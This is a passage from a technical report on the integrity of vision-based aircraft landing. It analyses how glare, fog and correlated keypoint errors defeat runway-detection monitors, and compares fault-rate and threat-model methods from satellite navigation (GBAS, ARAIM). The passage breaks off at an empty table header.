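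Rain and dirt usually affect only part of the image. A drop on the lens bends the light that passes through it, and dirt blocks or scatters light. The residual monitor can detect faults such as one displaced runway corner. From 2 km, however, the runway occupies only about 1.4° by 1.8° of the camera's view. A drop on the lens is out of focus and affects a wide patch of the image, so it can distort or hide all four corners at once.

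Darkness hides the painted edges completely. The camera can compensate by lengthening the exposure, which adds motion blur, or by amplifying the signal, which adds noise. Runway lights outline the runway at night, but ICAO allows them to stand up to 3 m outside its edges. A network that treats the lights as the edges could measure the runway as 6 m wider than the width in the database. That is more than the 5 m difference that caused the 18 m height error in the earlier example.

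### Why averaging helps less than expected

Most of these causes affect the whole runway, and averaging over keypoints reduces only the part of the error that differs between them. The formula for correlated images of one runway also applies here. If the errors at any two keypoints have a correlation of 0.1, thirty keypoints are equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones, and no number of keypoints is equivalent to more than ten. Going from four keypoints to thirty would then reduce the noise by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.7. Bruvik and colleagues' calculation allows for a known correlation between the two coordinates of one keypoint but treats errors at different keypoints as independent. Adding a correlation between keypoints would be difficult because haze and glare change that correlation from one approach to the next.

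Image degradation also weakens Valentin and colleagues' argument that many independent sources of error produce a Gaussian total error, because a single source, such as low sun, can dominate.

The residual exposes independent errors much better than shared ones. Suppose haze triples the noise to 3 pixels but the network still predicts 1 pixel. If the errors are independent, the corners no longer fit any pose well, and the monitor rejects about 28 per cent of images, or 62 per cent with attitude supplied, so the problem is obvious within a few frames. If the corners move together, they can still fit a pose, and the monitor raises few extra alarms. Valentin and colleagues note that perfectly correlated pixel errors can make the fault impossible to detect.

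Errors are also correlated between successive frames. A standard Kalman filter assumes that each measurement's error is independent of the previous one. In a doctoral thesis, Gopaul (2018) points out that this assumption fails for motion estimated from successive camera images, so the filter is no longer optimal. With the three-second correlation found in Daedalean's tests, 180 frames over 30 seconds provide about as much information as ten independent measurements. A filter that treats all 180 as independent would understate the standard deviation of their average by a factor of about four.

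Engineers can add a *shaping filter*, which models how an error persists from one measurement to the next, but they need to know the error's correlation time, which may be far longer than three seconds. The sun moves only about 0.6° across the sky during a 150-second approach, and a smear on the lens may not move at all. The errors they cause are closer to a constant bias, which averaging does not remove. The next aircraft to land also faces nearly the same sun, so twenty test approaches flown in one evening are far from twenty independent trials.

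Shared causes also produce long runs of missed detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If a detector misses 10 per cent of frames independently, the probability of missing any given 14 consecutive frames is 10⁻¹⁴. If the average miss rate is the same but the misses are concentrated in patches of fog where the detector fails on nine frames out of ten, the probability within a patch is about 23 per cent.

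### Three monitors on clean images

Dario and colleagues measured how well monitors catch such failures, using their small detector and its 2,212 test images of 79 unfamiliar runways. The detector made an error on 20.2 per cent of the images before the researchers degraded any. Its precision was 87 per cent and its recall 78 per cent, which suggests that about half of the errors were badly placed boxes and the rest were runways for which it reported nothing. (The recall implies slightly more errors than 20.2 per cent, so the two sets of figures may use different settings.)

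The researchers built one monitor for each of their three kinds of data threat:

- **The ODD monitor** compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the approach cone.
- **The input monitor** measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
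- **The network monitor** examines values from the last layer of the network. The researchers recorded these values for correct detections in training, grouped them and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

The table gives the results as percentages of all the test images, except in the last column, which follows from the others.

| Monitors in use | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
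|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| ODD and input | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5% |
| ODD and network | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| Input and network | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors removed about half of the errors, but they also rejected correct detections in 31.1 per cent of all images. In total they rejected about 41 per cent of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed about 41 per cent of the errors. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. Most of that improvement came from the network monitor, and adding the input monitor to the other two brought none. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors catch different errors but conclude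 that availability is still too low for a safety-critical system.

### The same monitors on degraded images

The researchers then applied five types of corruption to all 2,212 images, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor cannot detect these changes because the aircraft's position stays the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. The next table shows the input monitor's results, again as percentages of all images. Each cell lists the results for mild, medium and strong corruption, in that order.

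| Corruption | Wrong with no monitor | Wrong, accepted by input monitor | Correct, rejected by input monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28.1 / 45.1 / 60.5 | 4.3 / 0.5 / 0 | 57.2 / 53.7 / 39.5 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 / 42.1 / 61.6 | 17.3 / 0 / 0 | 26.7 / 57.9 / 38.4 |
| Fog | 24.2 / 26.1 / 29.3 | 15.3 / 6.2 / 1.2 | 31.1 / 58.7 / 66.6 |
| Frosted blur | 27.2 / 38.6 / 40.7 | 22.0 / 32.7 / 12.4 | 14.4 / 13.4 / 43.3 |
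| Gaussian noise | 31.9 / 60.0 / 81.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 67.9 / 40.0 / 18.4 |

The detector's error rates ranged from 24.2 per cent in mild fog to 81.6 per cent in strong noise. The input monitor rejected every image with medium or strong noise, which blocked all the errors but left no images for navigation. Even with mild noise, where the detector was right on 68 per cent of images, the monitor rejected nearly all of those correct results.

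With frosted blur, by contrast, the monitor accepted about 81 per cent of the wrong images at the mild setting and 85 per cent at the medium one. It rejected 19 to 20 per cent of all images at both settings, the same share as with clean images, so it hardly reacted to the blur. This corruption imitates frosted glass by swapping nearby pixels, which probably leaves all four measured properties close to their usual values. Adding the network monitor did not solve the problem. At the medium setting, about 41 per cent of the images that passed both monitors were wrong, compared with 38.6 per cent when neither was used.

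The network monitor was weak against most corruptions. In strong noise, the detector made errors on 81.6% of images, and the monitor rejected erroneous images amounting to only 4.7% of all images. The monitor checks detections, so it may have had nothing to check when the detector found no runway. A missed runway would leave a landing system without guidance but would not mislead it. Dario and colleagues count both missed runways and misleading detections as hazards, so their figures for degraded images overstate the integrity problem by an unknown amount.

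They consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. That holds on average over many approaches, but an aircraft that flies into fog captures one corrupted frame after another, so the monitor would interrupt guidance for much of that approach.

The experiment is weak evidence of how a finished system would perform, because the researchers used the smallest version of their detector and trained it for only 20 passes through clean synthetic images. The error rate in a given fog depends partly on the network and its training. In Levy Birkental and colleagues' tests, training on degraded images raised mean average precision by up to 0.32 in fog but reduced accuracy in clear air by 9.1 per cent, and the detector still failed in the thickest fog.

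The corruptions are artificial too, and the researchers applied them one at a time to separate images. The test therefore omits combinations such as glare on a dirty lens, and it cannot show how long errors last, which would take a sequence of images. It also scores bounding boxes, and from 2 km a box could be 32 pixels too far to one side and still count as correct. Those scores cannot be used to measure the increase in corner noise or any corner bias, both of which are needed to calculate a protection level.

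### What an aircraft could measure

A threat model for degraded images would need parameters with stated bounds, and the aircraft would have to know in flight whether conditions were within them. The candidates differ greatly in how easy they are to measure:

- **Sun angle.** Software can calculate the sun's direction accurately from the date, the time and a rough position. A limit on the angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight would be easy to enforce, and airlines could predict when it would make a runway unavailable. The angle does not show how strongly a wet runway reflects the light or how much a dirty lens scatters it.
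- **Motion during exposure.** Gyroscopes measure the rotation and the camera controls the exposure time, so software can calculate the length of the smear in pixels for every frame.
- **Visibility.** Airports measure it over short horizontal paths near the ground. The camera looks along a slanting path several kilometres long, which may cross layers of haze that the instruments never sample. Estimating visibility from the image requires an object of known contrast at a known distance, and the obvious candidate is the runway that the system is trying to find.
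- **Contrast.** Software can measure it directly at the runway's edges, where it reflects the combined effect of fog, glare and darkness. But a taxiway's edges may have excellent contrast, so the measurement is useful only if another sensor confirms where the runway should be.
- **Contamination.** Dirt stays at the same pixels while the scene moves, so software can look for patches that do not change. Raindrops come and go and are harder to identify. The share of the lens that is dirty is a poor parameter, because one small patch in the wrong place can hide the entire runway.

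Sun angle and motion could be bounded now. For visibility, the aircraft would need either a better measurement along its line of sight or a limit high enough to allow for the difference between visibility along that path and what the airport's instruments measure.

Engineers would also have to establish how large the corner errors are at each value. For GBAS, a formula converts an ionospheric gradient into a range error. For a camera, the conversion depends on the network, and existing fog tests do not provide it. Dario and colleagues found that their strongest fog raised the error rate by only nine percentage points, while Levy Birkental and colleagues' detector almost stopped working in their fog test. Levy Birkental and colleagues used an artificial pattern that thickens fog towards the centre of the image, where most of the drones are. They warn that this pattern does not represent real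 distances, so nobody can convert its fog levels into kilometres of visibility.

Suitable runway images are also scarce. *LARD 2.0* contains only good-weather images, partly because its satellite-based sources cannot simulate clouds and barely support night scenes. Zhu and colleagues can vary light and weather in their PASS simulator while keeping the flight path fixed, but they caution that simulated data cannot replace validation on real flights.

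## Building a bounded threat model for images

The six steps behind the GBAS threat model run from observing a disturbance to keeping its bounds current. Low sun is a good condition for trying them on a camera because it is predictable and recurs every clear evening on a west-facing runway.

### Low sun on one runway

Take the example aircraft 2 km from the threshold, with 1 pixel of noise and with attitude supplied by inertial sensors.

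Observation is the first obstacle, because runway corners have no archive like the one behind the ionospheric bounds. Those bounds came from permanent receiver networks, and an ICAO task force for Asia and the Pacific could even use the FAA's software to extract gradients from its own records. Zhu and colleagues point out that public runway datasets consist mainly of separate images with two-dimensional labels, without a continuous record of the aircraft's position or labels for the conditions. Studies of vision-based landing also rarely describe their ODD in detail, according to *LARD 2.0*, which makes their results hard to combine.

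Describing the disturbance by a few parameters works much better. Glare changes a huge number of pixels, but the solver uses only the four corners. Suppose the bright background swallows the runway's edges, so that the network places both side edges $a$ pixels too far inwards and the far end $c$ pixels too low in the image, which brings it closer to the aircraft. From this position, the camera geometry gives errors in height and distance, in metres, of about

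$$e_h = 0.64\,a + 0.57\,c \qquad\qquad e_d = 13\,a + 10\,c$$

The aircraft appears higher and further away than it is. These formulas are as simple as those for GBAS. For example, *Closed-Form Study of Undetected Range Errors Induced by Ionospheric Anomalies* used exhaustive simulations to express the largest undetected range error as a linear function of the gradient and its relative speed.

The bounds are the weak point of this threat model. The table's ranges for the sun's angle and the ambient light come from simulated landings in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023). Li, Yang and colleagues chose ranges that included conditions in which their system worked, so these are not natural limits. The two pixel limits are invented for illustration.

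| Item | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's angle relative to the runway | −6° to 34° | Simulated by Li and colleagues |
| Ambient light (normal = 1) | 0.2 to 1.2 | Simulated by Li and colleagues, in arbitrary units |
| Inward shift of side edges, $a$ | 0 to 3 pixels | Illustrative |
| Shift of far end, $c$ | 0 to 6 pixels | Illustrative |
| Duration | Whole approach | The sun moves about 0.6° in 150 seconds |
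| Probability | 1 while the sun is in range | GBAS practice |
| Worst undetected error | 5.3 m in height, 99 m in distance | Calculated from the illustrative shifts |
| Mitigation | Add 5.3 m to the vertical protection level, or withdraw guidance | Follows from the illustrative error |

With both shifts at their limits, the residual is about 4.3 standard deviations. The monitor's threshold is 5.6, so it accepts most of these images. The residual would have to be about 8.4 for the monitor to catch 999 in 1,000 of them. The aircraft also still appears to be on its path on the display, because on a 3° slope an aircraft 99 m further back should be about 5.2 m higher. For the same reason, guidance along the slope stays nearly correct. The error matters when the crew or another system relies on the height or distance itself, for example to recognise the decision height.

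Bruvik and colleagues' vertical protection level for this position is about 6 m. Adding the error from glare raises it to 11.3 m, which is above the stricter 10 m alert limit but below the looser 15 m one. If both pixel limits were halved, the total would be 8.7 m, and the camera could stay in use under either alert limit. Choosing between the two sets of pixel limits would require corner errors measured on real approaches into low sun.

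Once engineers have a bound, they can apply it easily, because the sun's position is known. Keeping the bound current is harder than it is for GBAS, because the corner errors can change whenever developers retrain the network.

### Why a network's errors are hard to map

The geometry that relates the runway corners in an image to the aircraft's position is known, but the threat model still needs to describe how conditions shift those corners. An ionospheric front can be described with only four parameters, whereas the corner shifts may depend on the sun, haze, wet pavement, dirt on the lens, the state of the paint, the surrounding landscape, and the aircraft's position and attitude. Nobody can be sure that this list is complete.

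No known law connects these conditions to the error, either. If an ionospheric gradient doubles, the range error doubles, so engineers know that the steepest front is the most dangerous. But a network can work in bright light and in dim light and still fail somewhere in between, so testing only the extremes of each parameter would miss that failure.

Retraining adds a further difficulty because a retrained network may handle glare better and haze worse, and only new tests can reveal the change. In contrast, a new satellite navigation receiver design does not change the ionosphere, and engineers can recalculate the ionosphere's effect on the range error from a formula.

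### Searching for the regions where a system fails

Researchers have developed several ways to find dangerous conditions without knowing such a law. Li and colleagues' 2023 work uses a *perception contract*, which assigns to each true state $x$ of the aircraft a set $M(x)$ of estimates that the vision system may return. The real system, $o$, has to stay within that set in every permitted environment $e$:

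$$o(x,e)\in M(x)$$

This condition is called conformance. The contract must also be correct, meaning the aircraft stays in a safe corridor whichever estimates from the set it receives. Engineers can then prove safety from the contract and the flight dynamics, without analysing the network.

Li and colleagues' algorithm learns the sets from sampled images and calculates every position the aircraft could reach. If any lie outside the corridor, it removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, splits up the starting positions and tries again. The simulated aircraft began 2.3 km from touchdown and 120 m up, and flew a 3° slope at only 10 m/s. After twelve rounds, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions for which it could prove that the aircraft would stay inside the corridor.

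That set had a hole where ambient light was close to normal and the sun was at 14° to 23°, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its keypoints. At the same sun angles but with about half the normal ambient light, the sun made up for the dimness and the system worked reliably. No single limit on sun angle or brightness would separate the good conditions from the bad ones. The aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 random simulations inside the accepted set, but left the corridor in eight out of ten outside the set.

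The proof depends on the vision system always conforming to the contract, but it conformed on only 92.4 per cent of the samples. Li and colleagues had aimed for 90 per cent, and used about 40,000 samples to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. By the same formula, estimating it to within 10⁻⁷ would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ samples. Even if every sample conformed, the test would need about 70 million. Either result would hold only for the mix of conditions the researchers sampled, as they acknowledge.

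Later work addresses parts of this problem. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) verifies a probabilistic model of the whole system and validates that model in the environment where the system will operate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts to infer the uncertainty in the true state from the vision system's output. Conformance must be tested empirically there too, because the vision system is too complex for a proof.

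*Reachability analysis* can also work backwards from failure to find all the starting states from which a system will eventually fail. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) applied it to a simulated Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimated the aircraft's offset and heading from the centreline, and a simple controller steered. The analysis took about a million samples and 15 hours. The researchers estimated that simulating a full run from every sample would take about 70 days.

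From one starting point, the aircraft left the runway in the morning but not at night. In good light the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and in the dark it could not detect that marking. From another starting point, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night, because the network could not detect the centreline. Because less light made the system safer in one place and more dangerous in another, a bound on brightness alone cannot separate safe conditions from unsafe ones.

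Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to train one model of the failure regions for all five runways in the study. Training was unstable because the runways looked very different, so they used a separate model for each. They warn that retraining a controller on its known failures can introduce new ones, and that developers must then repeat the analysis.

A third approach is to let an algorithm choose which conditions to simulate. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested a runway detector in the X-Plane flight simulator, varying only the distance and the glide angle and counting a missed runway as a failure. After each round, the algorithm updated a statistical map of where failures were likely. It then picked new points where the map was uncertain, where a failure region seemed to end, or where failures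 were likely and relevant to normal flying.

The algorithm found 571 failures in 999 runs, in several separate regions. Weighted by how often aircraft were assumed to fly at each distance and angle, the failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³. The same number of runs under randomly drawn conditions would have found about six failures. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed mix of approaches, and they leave open whether the simulator is realistic enough. In 2023 the method was already supplementing the evidence for the FAA's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

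Two parameters are easy to cover, since 999 runs give a grid of about 32 steps per parameter. A grid that fine over the six parameters of the LARD approach cone would need about a billion runs, even without varying the weather. A guided search needs fewer runs than a grid, but the more points it skips, the more it relies on the error varying smoothly between the points it tests.

Theau and Ducoffe tested that reliance in 2026 on a complete chain from image to position. They rotated 100 runway images and changed their contrast, looking for the combination of rotation and contrast that caused the largest position error in each image. A gradient search, which always moves in the direction that increases the error, did worse than picking values at random because it kept getting stuck on small local peaks.

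A global search, which divides the range into boxes and concentrates on the most promising ones, did better. With up to 10° of rotation either way and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, it pushed the median error past 1,000 m in two seconds per image. LARD's approach cone also allows 10° of roll either way. Theau and Ducoffe scored a lost runway as a 5,000 m error, so the median includes missing positions as well as wrong ones. Within 2.6 km, rotations of about 15° were enough to make the chain fail on nine images in ten, while further out it took about 30°.

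The global search narrowed the area that might contain the worst case by over 80 per cent in ten rounds. It is guaranteed to find that case only if it runs indefinitely, so the ten rounds help engineers decide where to look but do not prove the rest safe. The guarantee also requires a limit on how fast the error can change. It therefore does not cover one of the most dangerous faults, in which the network switches from one candidate runway to another and the estimated position jumps.

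### Making the problem smaller

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by bounding keypoint errors instead of describing everything that might happen to the pixels. The low-sun example needed only two numbers. But engineers still have to show that the corners cannot move further than the bound allows.

Luo and Liu (2026) prove such limits for small families of images in *From Decoupled to Coupled*. Each family consists of every possible blend of one image and several altered versions of it. An optimisation program searches for a blend that would push the keypoints outside the permitted errors. If it finds none, the limit is proved for the whole family. If it finds one, the result is inconclusive, because the program overestimates the range of outputs the network can produce.

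Their method limits the errors of all the keypoints jointly, which suits a runway. If all four corners move 2 pixels to the left, the example aircraft appears less than a metre from its true position. If the side edges each move 2 pixels inwards, it appears about 27 m too far away. A separate limit for each corner would have to be strict enough to reject the second case, so it would also reject harmless errors like the first.

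Blends of images can represent even haze over a fixed view, but not the motion of an aircraft. A halfway blend of two images taken from different positions shows two faint runways instead of one runway at an intermediate position. Engineers would need a new proof for each viewpoint.

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) build a model that calculates how a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking, should look from any position in a given region. They use it to train a network whose position error has a proven limit. The limit applies if the object is fully visible and the black-and-white image differs from the calculated one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. It would still be unclear whether glare on a runway in low sun stays within that amount.

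A second response is to narrow the ODD, as Li and colleagues' algorithm does when it removes bad lighting conditions. Restricting sun angle would work in flight, with some loss of availability. But the hole in their accepted set also involves ambient light, which the aircraft would have to measure on a scale that matches the simulator's.

Engineers could also model one cause at a time, as they do in satellite navigation, where the ionosphere and satellite clocks have separate threat models. Separate models for sun, haze and motion blur would be much easier to build than a single model covering every cause. They would be safe to combine only if the causes did not interact. The simulated landings show that they do, since the same sun angle helped in dim light and did harm in normal light. Tests would therefore have to cover at least the plausible pairs of causes, and ten causes make 45 possible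 pairs.

The most promising reply is to record camera images on ordinary flights. A fleet of airliners carrying cameras would be the nearest equivalent to the receiver networks used to derive the GBAS bounds. Developers could also run each retrained network on the whole archive of images to measure its errors again. Christensen and colleagues' method for deriving an ODD from data suits such an archive. It merges near-identical records so that common conditions do not outweigh rare ones, and keeps the number of occurrences as separate evidence of coverage.

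Measuring the errors would be difficult. At 2 km, one pixel corresponds to about 27 cm of sideways movement or 0.008° of rotation, so the aircraft would need a reference position and attitude at least that accurate. People could mark the corners by hand instead, but they may not see them in strong glare either.

The archive would also have to be large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that glare causes shifts beyond the assumed pixel limits on fewer than 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches, the fault rate that Thys and colleagues use, engineers would need about 19,000 independent low-sun approaches with no such shift. If each evening counts as one independent approach, collecting them at a single runway would take more than 50 years. Using many runways would shorten this, provided that the network's errors in glare are similar across runways.

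### The PASS simulator

Simulation could supply conditions that a fleet rarely meets. Zhu and colleagues' PASS, from October 2026, generates continuous approaches in a game engine, with images from two cameras and matching inertial data. Users can keep the flight path and camera the same while changing the light, the weather or the runway's appearance, or adding birds that hide part of the view. Any change in the corner errors then comes from the condition they changed.

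PASS can also create faults that do not show in the image. Users can reproduce an outdated database by moving the stored runway coordinates while leaving the simulated runway in place. They can also give the navigation software a wrong camera calibration.

Because the simulator contains the exact aircraft position and runway geometry, software can calculate where each corner should appear and compare that with the network's estimate. Repeating this over an approach gives the measurements missing from the low-sun table, at least for a simulated sun. Users would have to allow for the difference between cameras. From 2 km, a runway 50 m wide spans about 24 pixels in PASS and 184 in the example camera's image, so a 1-pixel shift in PASS is equivalent to a shift of almost 8 pixels in the example.

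PASS provides data but leaves other software to calculate the protection level. To check the data, Zhu and colleagues ran two open-source navigation programs on approaches to three airports. The average position error after 30 seconds ranged from 3 m to 41 m, depending on the program and the airport. The researchers present these results as evidence that the data are usable, but do not claim that either program is accurate enough for landing.

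They also measured how closely the simulated scenes resemble real ones. A general-purpose vision network reduced each image to 384 numbers, and a second program placed all the images on a two-dimensional map. The researchers sorted the airports into coastal, desert, mountainous and urban categories. A simulated image passed if it was closer to real images of its own category than to those of at least two of the other three.

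The researchers compared 404 simulated images with 469 real ones from LARD and online videos. In five runs of the mapping program, between 90.1 and 94.8 per cent of the simulated images passed. Coastal images from the middle of the approach did worst, with only 20 of 41 passing in four of the five runs. This was no better than chance, since an image whose closeness to the four categories was random would pass half the time. When the researchers merged the coastal and urban categories and left out 61 mixed scenes, the average pass rate over 50 runs was 98.1 per cent.

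A high pass rate does not validate a bound on corner errors. A simulated coastal airport passes the test if it looks more like real coastal airports than like deserts. Moving every runway edge by 3 pixels would hardly affect the result, but it would shift the example aircraft's computed position by about 80 m. The test also pools ordinary scenes, whereas a bound depends on the most extreme ones, such as those with the strongest glare. A network may also be sensitive to rendering details that barely change a scene's overall look, as *LARD 2.0*'s X-Plane detector was.

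Zhu and colleagues treat a pass rate above 90 per cent as a working criterion rather than a safety threshold. They could not match real and simulated images one to one because the aircraft's position and the camera's properties were unknown for many of the real images.

To validate a bound, engineers would need pairs of real and simulated images with the same runway, aircraft position and sun, so that they could compare the corner errors. Moss and colleagues suggest a similar method for their detector. They would use the search to choose conditions that are safe to fly, test those in the air and compare the results with the simulator's. Low sun would be a practical condition to test first, because a crew can fly the approach by eye in clear weather while the camera system only records.

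## What an undefined fault space does to an integrity claim

An integrity claim has to cover every way a network can misplace the runway's corners, including those nobody has thought of, because a 30 m position error is equally dangerous whatever caused it. A validated bound for low sun would cover only one of these. Engineers can calculate much of the effect that an incomplete fault list has on the claim. That effect depends more on whether faults occur together than on how often they occur.

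### Why unrestricted faults make the bound infinite

Take the linear model behind the keypoint monitor and let the fault $f$ be anything at all:

$$z = H\beta + v + f$$

The solver's estimate and the residual are then

$$\hat\beta = H^{\dagger}z, \qquad r = (I-HH^{\dagger})(v+f), \qquad H^{\dagger}=(H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}$$

Now suppose the fault has the form $f = Hc$, where $c$ is some change of pose. Since $H^{\dagger}H = I$,

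$$\hat\beta-\beta = c + H^{\dagger}v, \qquad r = (I-HH^{\dagger})v$$

All of $c$ ends up in the computed pose, and the residual contains only ordinary noise. For the example aircraft, a fault with a sideways $c$ of 30 m moves both near corners about 110 pixels and both far corners about 44 pixels in the same direction. The residual is no larger when $c$ is 300 m.

Therefore, for any proposed protection level, some fault causes an error above that level and almost never triggers an alarm. That fault hypothesis contributes its full probability to the sum in the integrity condition. If its probability is above the budget, no finite bound satisfies the condition, which is why Bruvik and colleagues call the unrestricted protection level infinite.

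Faults that leave no residual would almost never occur if faults were random, but real faults are not random. Such faults fill only six of the eight dimensions in which eight pixel coordinates can vary, and only six of sixty with thirty keypoints. When a network mistakes one parallel runway for another, however, the geometry of the camera shifts all the corners in exactly the pattern that leaves no residual.

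Designers have made the bound finite in two ways. Bruvik and colleagues limit the number of faulty keypoints but not the size of the error. GBAS engineers instead limit the size of the disturbance. The low-sun model takes the same approach, so it can include faults that affect all four corners at once. In both cases, the protection level is valid only if the limit holds in the real world.

### What the limit leaves unmonitored

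If each of four corners fails independently with probability $p$, the unmonitored risk is about $6p^2$, which gives the earlier figure of 6 × 10⁻⁸ for $p = 10^{-4}$. Bruvik and colleagues treat this term as negligible and drop it from their derivation, although their algorithm still calculates it and subtracts it from the budget.

Their 10⁻⁴ has no time attached to it. If it is the probability that a corner is faulty in a given image, the risk over a whole approach is higher, because new faults can begin at any moment. Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, give the conversion for satellite faults. Their subject is advanced receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (ARAIM), in which a receiver checks signals from several satellite systems against one another. For two independent faults with mean durations $d_1$ and $d_2$, the probability that both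 are present at some point during a period $T$ is

$$P(T) = P\left(1+\frac{T}{d_1}+\frac{T}{d_2}\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability at a single moment. Suppose that corner faults last three seconds on average, about as long as the errors stayed correlated in Daedalean's tests. Over a 150-second approach the multiplier is 101, and 6 × 10⁻⁸ becomes 6 × 10⁻⁶, or thirty times a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷. If faults last 150 seconds on average, the multiplier is only 3, but double faults still take up 90 per cent of that budget.

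All of this assumes that corners fail independently. Suppose instead that on one approach in 100,000 a common cause shifts all four corners consistently. The unmonitored risk is then

$$P_{\mathrm{NM}} \approx 6p^2 + q = 6\times10^{-8} + 10^{-5}$$

where $q$ is the probability of the common cause. That uses up the whole of a 10⁻⁵ budget and exceeds a 2 × 10⁻⁷ budget fifty times. The right-hand side of the integrity condition becomes negative, so no protection level can satisfy it, however large. A better monitor doesn't help, because it reduces only the left-hand side.

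A little dependence is enough to reach this point. If each corner is faulty with probability 10⁻⁴ and one fault in ten affects all the corners, $q$ is already 10⁻⁵. If no other risk uses the budget, staying within 2 × 10⁻⁷ requires the common cause to occur on at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ of approaches, or about one in seven million, so only one corner fault in 700 could be shared.

Experience with conventional image processing suggests that faults shared by many measurements are far more common. According to *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, feature extraction often biases a large part of the measurements, sometimes more than half. If 60 per cent of the measurements have the same large bias, a monitor that rejects the minority does harm by discarding the good ones.

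### How satellite navigation treats shared faults

Walter, Blanch and colleagues (2019), in *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, distinguish *narrow faults*, which affect one satellite, from *wide faults*, in which a common cause affects several, such as a control centre error that puts bad data into the broadcasts of many satellites. In the 11 years of GPS data they considered, no known wide fault would have affected the two-frequency receivers that ARAIM uses. For vertical guidance, they still recommend a wide-fault probability of 10⁻⁴ rather than zero. In Bruvik and colleagues' calculation, the probability that all four corners fail is 10⁻¹⁶, a trillion times smaller, because the calculation treats the four failures as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

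A satellite receiver can tolerate a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ because it can compare GPS with a second constellation, such as Europe's Galileo. Blanch and colleagues require monitoring for any fault more likely than the total risk the integrity requirement allows, and they add the full probability of all unmonitored faults to the risk. Under that rule, a common-cause fault with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would need monitoring. But a monitor needs some measurements that the fault has not affected, and a camera has none if one network supplies every corner.

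ARAIM has one fault that could leave no residual even with several constellations. Each satellite operator uses predictions of the Earth's orientation to work out where its satellites are relative to the ground. If every operator used the same wrong prediction, all the measurements would be consistent with one wrong horizontal position. Walter and colleagues argue that the risk is negligible. In the historical record, the pole has never moved more than 25 cm in a day, and changes in the length of the day have had effects of similar size. Several agencies make the predictions separately, so an error of more than a metre should stand out. Wrong values would also reach the satellites at different times, so the aircraft could at first detect the disagreement.

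That argument uses knowledge from outside the monitor to limit a fault the monitor can't detect. A camera system would need a similar argument for when it locks onto the wrong runway, but the same reasoning doesn't apply there because the error can be hundreds of metres and all the corners jump in the same frame.

### Fault rates without a record

Thys and colleagues use a published camera fault rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and Bruvik and colleagues use 10⁻⁴. Neither figure comes from counting faults, and the two cover different events. The Thys figure covers a fault in any landmark during an approach, while the Bruvik figure applies to each keypoint, so with four corners the probability of at least one fault is about 4 × 10⁻⁴.

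The corresponding GPS figure does have a count behind it. Walter and colleagues define a fault as a ranging error beyond a fixed multiple of the broadcast standard deviation, so that all observers can agree on whether one has occurred. They found five narrow faults in 11 years, none of them after 2012. After $k$ faults in an observation time $T$, they estimate the rate as

$$\hat R = \frac{k+\tfrac12}{T}$$

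With 30 satellites, 11 years is about 2.9 million satellite-hours, which gives roughly 2 × 10⁻⁶ faults per hour. They prefer to take the worst three-year window, which gives 5.7 × 10⁻⁶. They still use the GPS commitment of 10⁻⁵ per hour, because they don't accept a rate below the operator's specification. For the newer Galileo, Alonso Alonso's *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* describes more than five years of data as starting to become statistically significant.

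Walter and colleagues also advise adding at least one fault to the count for a system with a short record. By their formula, a camera system would need about 9,400 approaches without a fault to support a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ as an average estimate. Supporting that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 19,000.

The formula assumes that faults occur independently and at a constant rate. Russia's GLONASS satellites violate both assumptions. Some fail again soon after recovering, and the number of faults per year went from 2 in 2015 to 31, 16 and 7 in the next three years. Walter and colleagues decline to validate the proposed GLONASS rate for that reason. A runway detector seems closer to GLONASS than to GPS, because its mistakes can also recur and its fault rate can change with retraining.

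What happens if the true fault rate $R$ is higher than the assumed one? Under Thys and colleagues' budget, the permitted probability of missed detection falls in proportion:

$$P_{\mathrm{MD}} = \frac{1.6\times10^{-7}}{R}$$

The table applies this to their rate and to rates ten and a hundred times higher. The third column gives the size of residual a four-corner monitor must catch that reliably, with attitude supplied and the false-alarm rate unchanged. The last column multiplies Bruvik and colleagues' 10⁻⁴ per corner by the same factors.

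| Vision faults per approach | Dangerous faults the monitor may miss | Residual it must catch | Two or more of four corners faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
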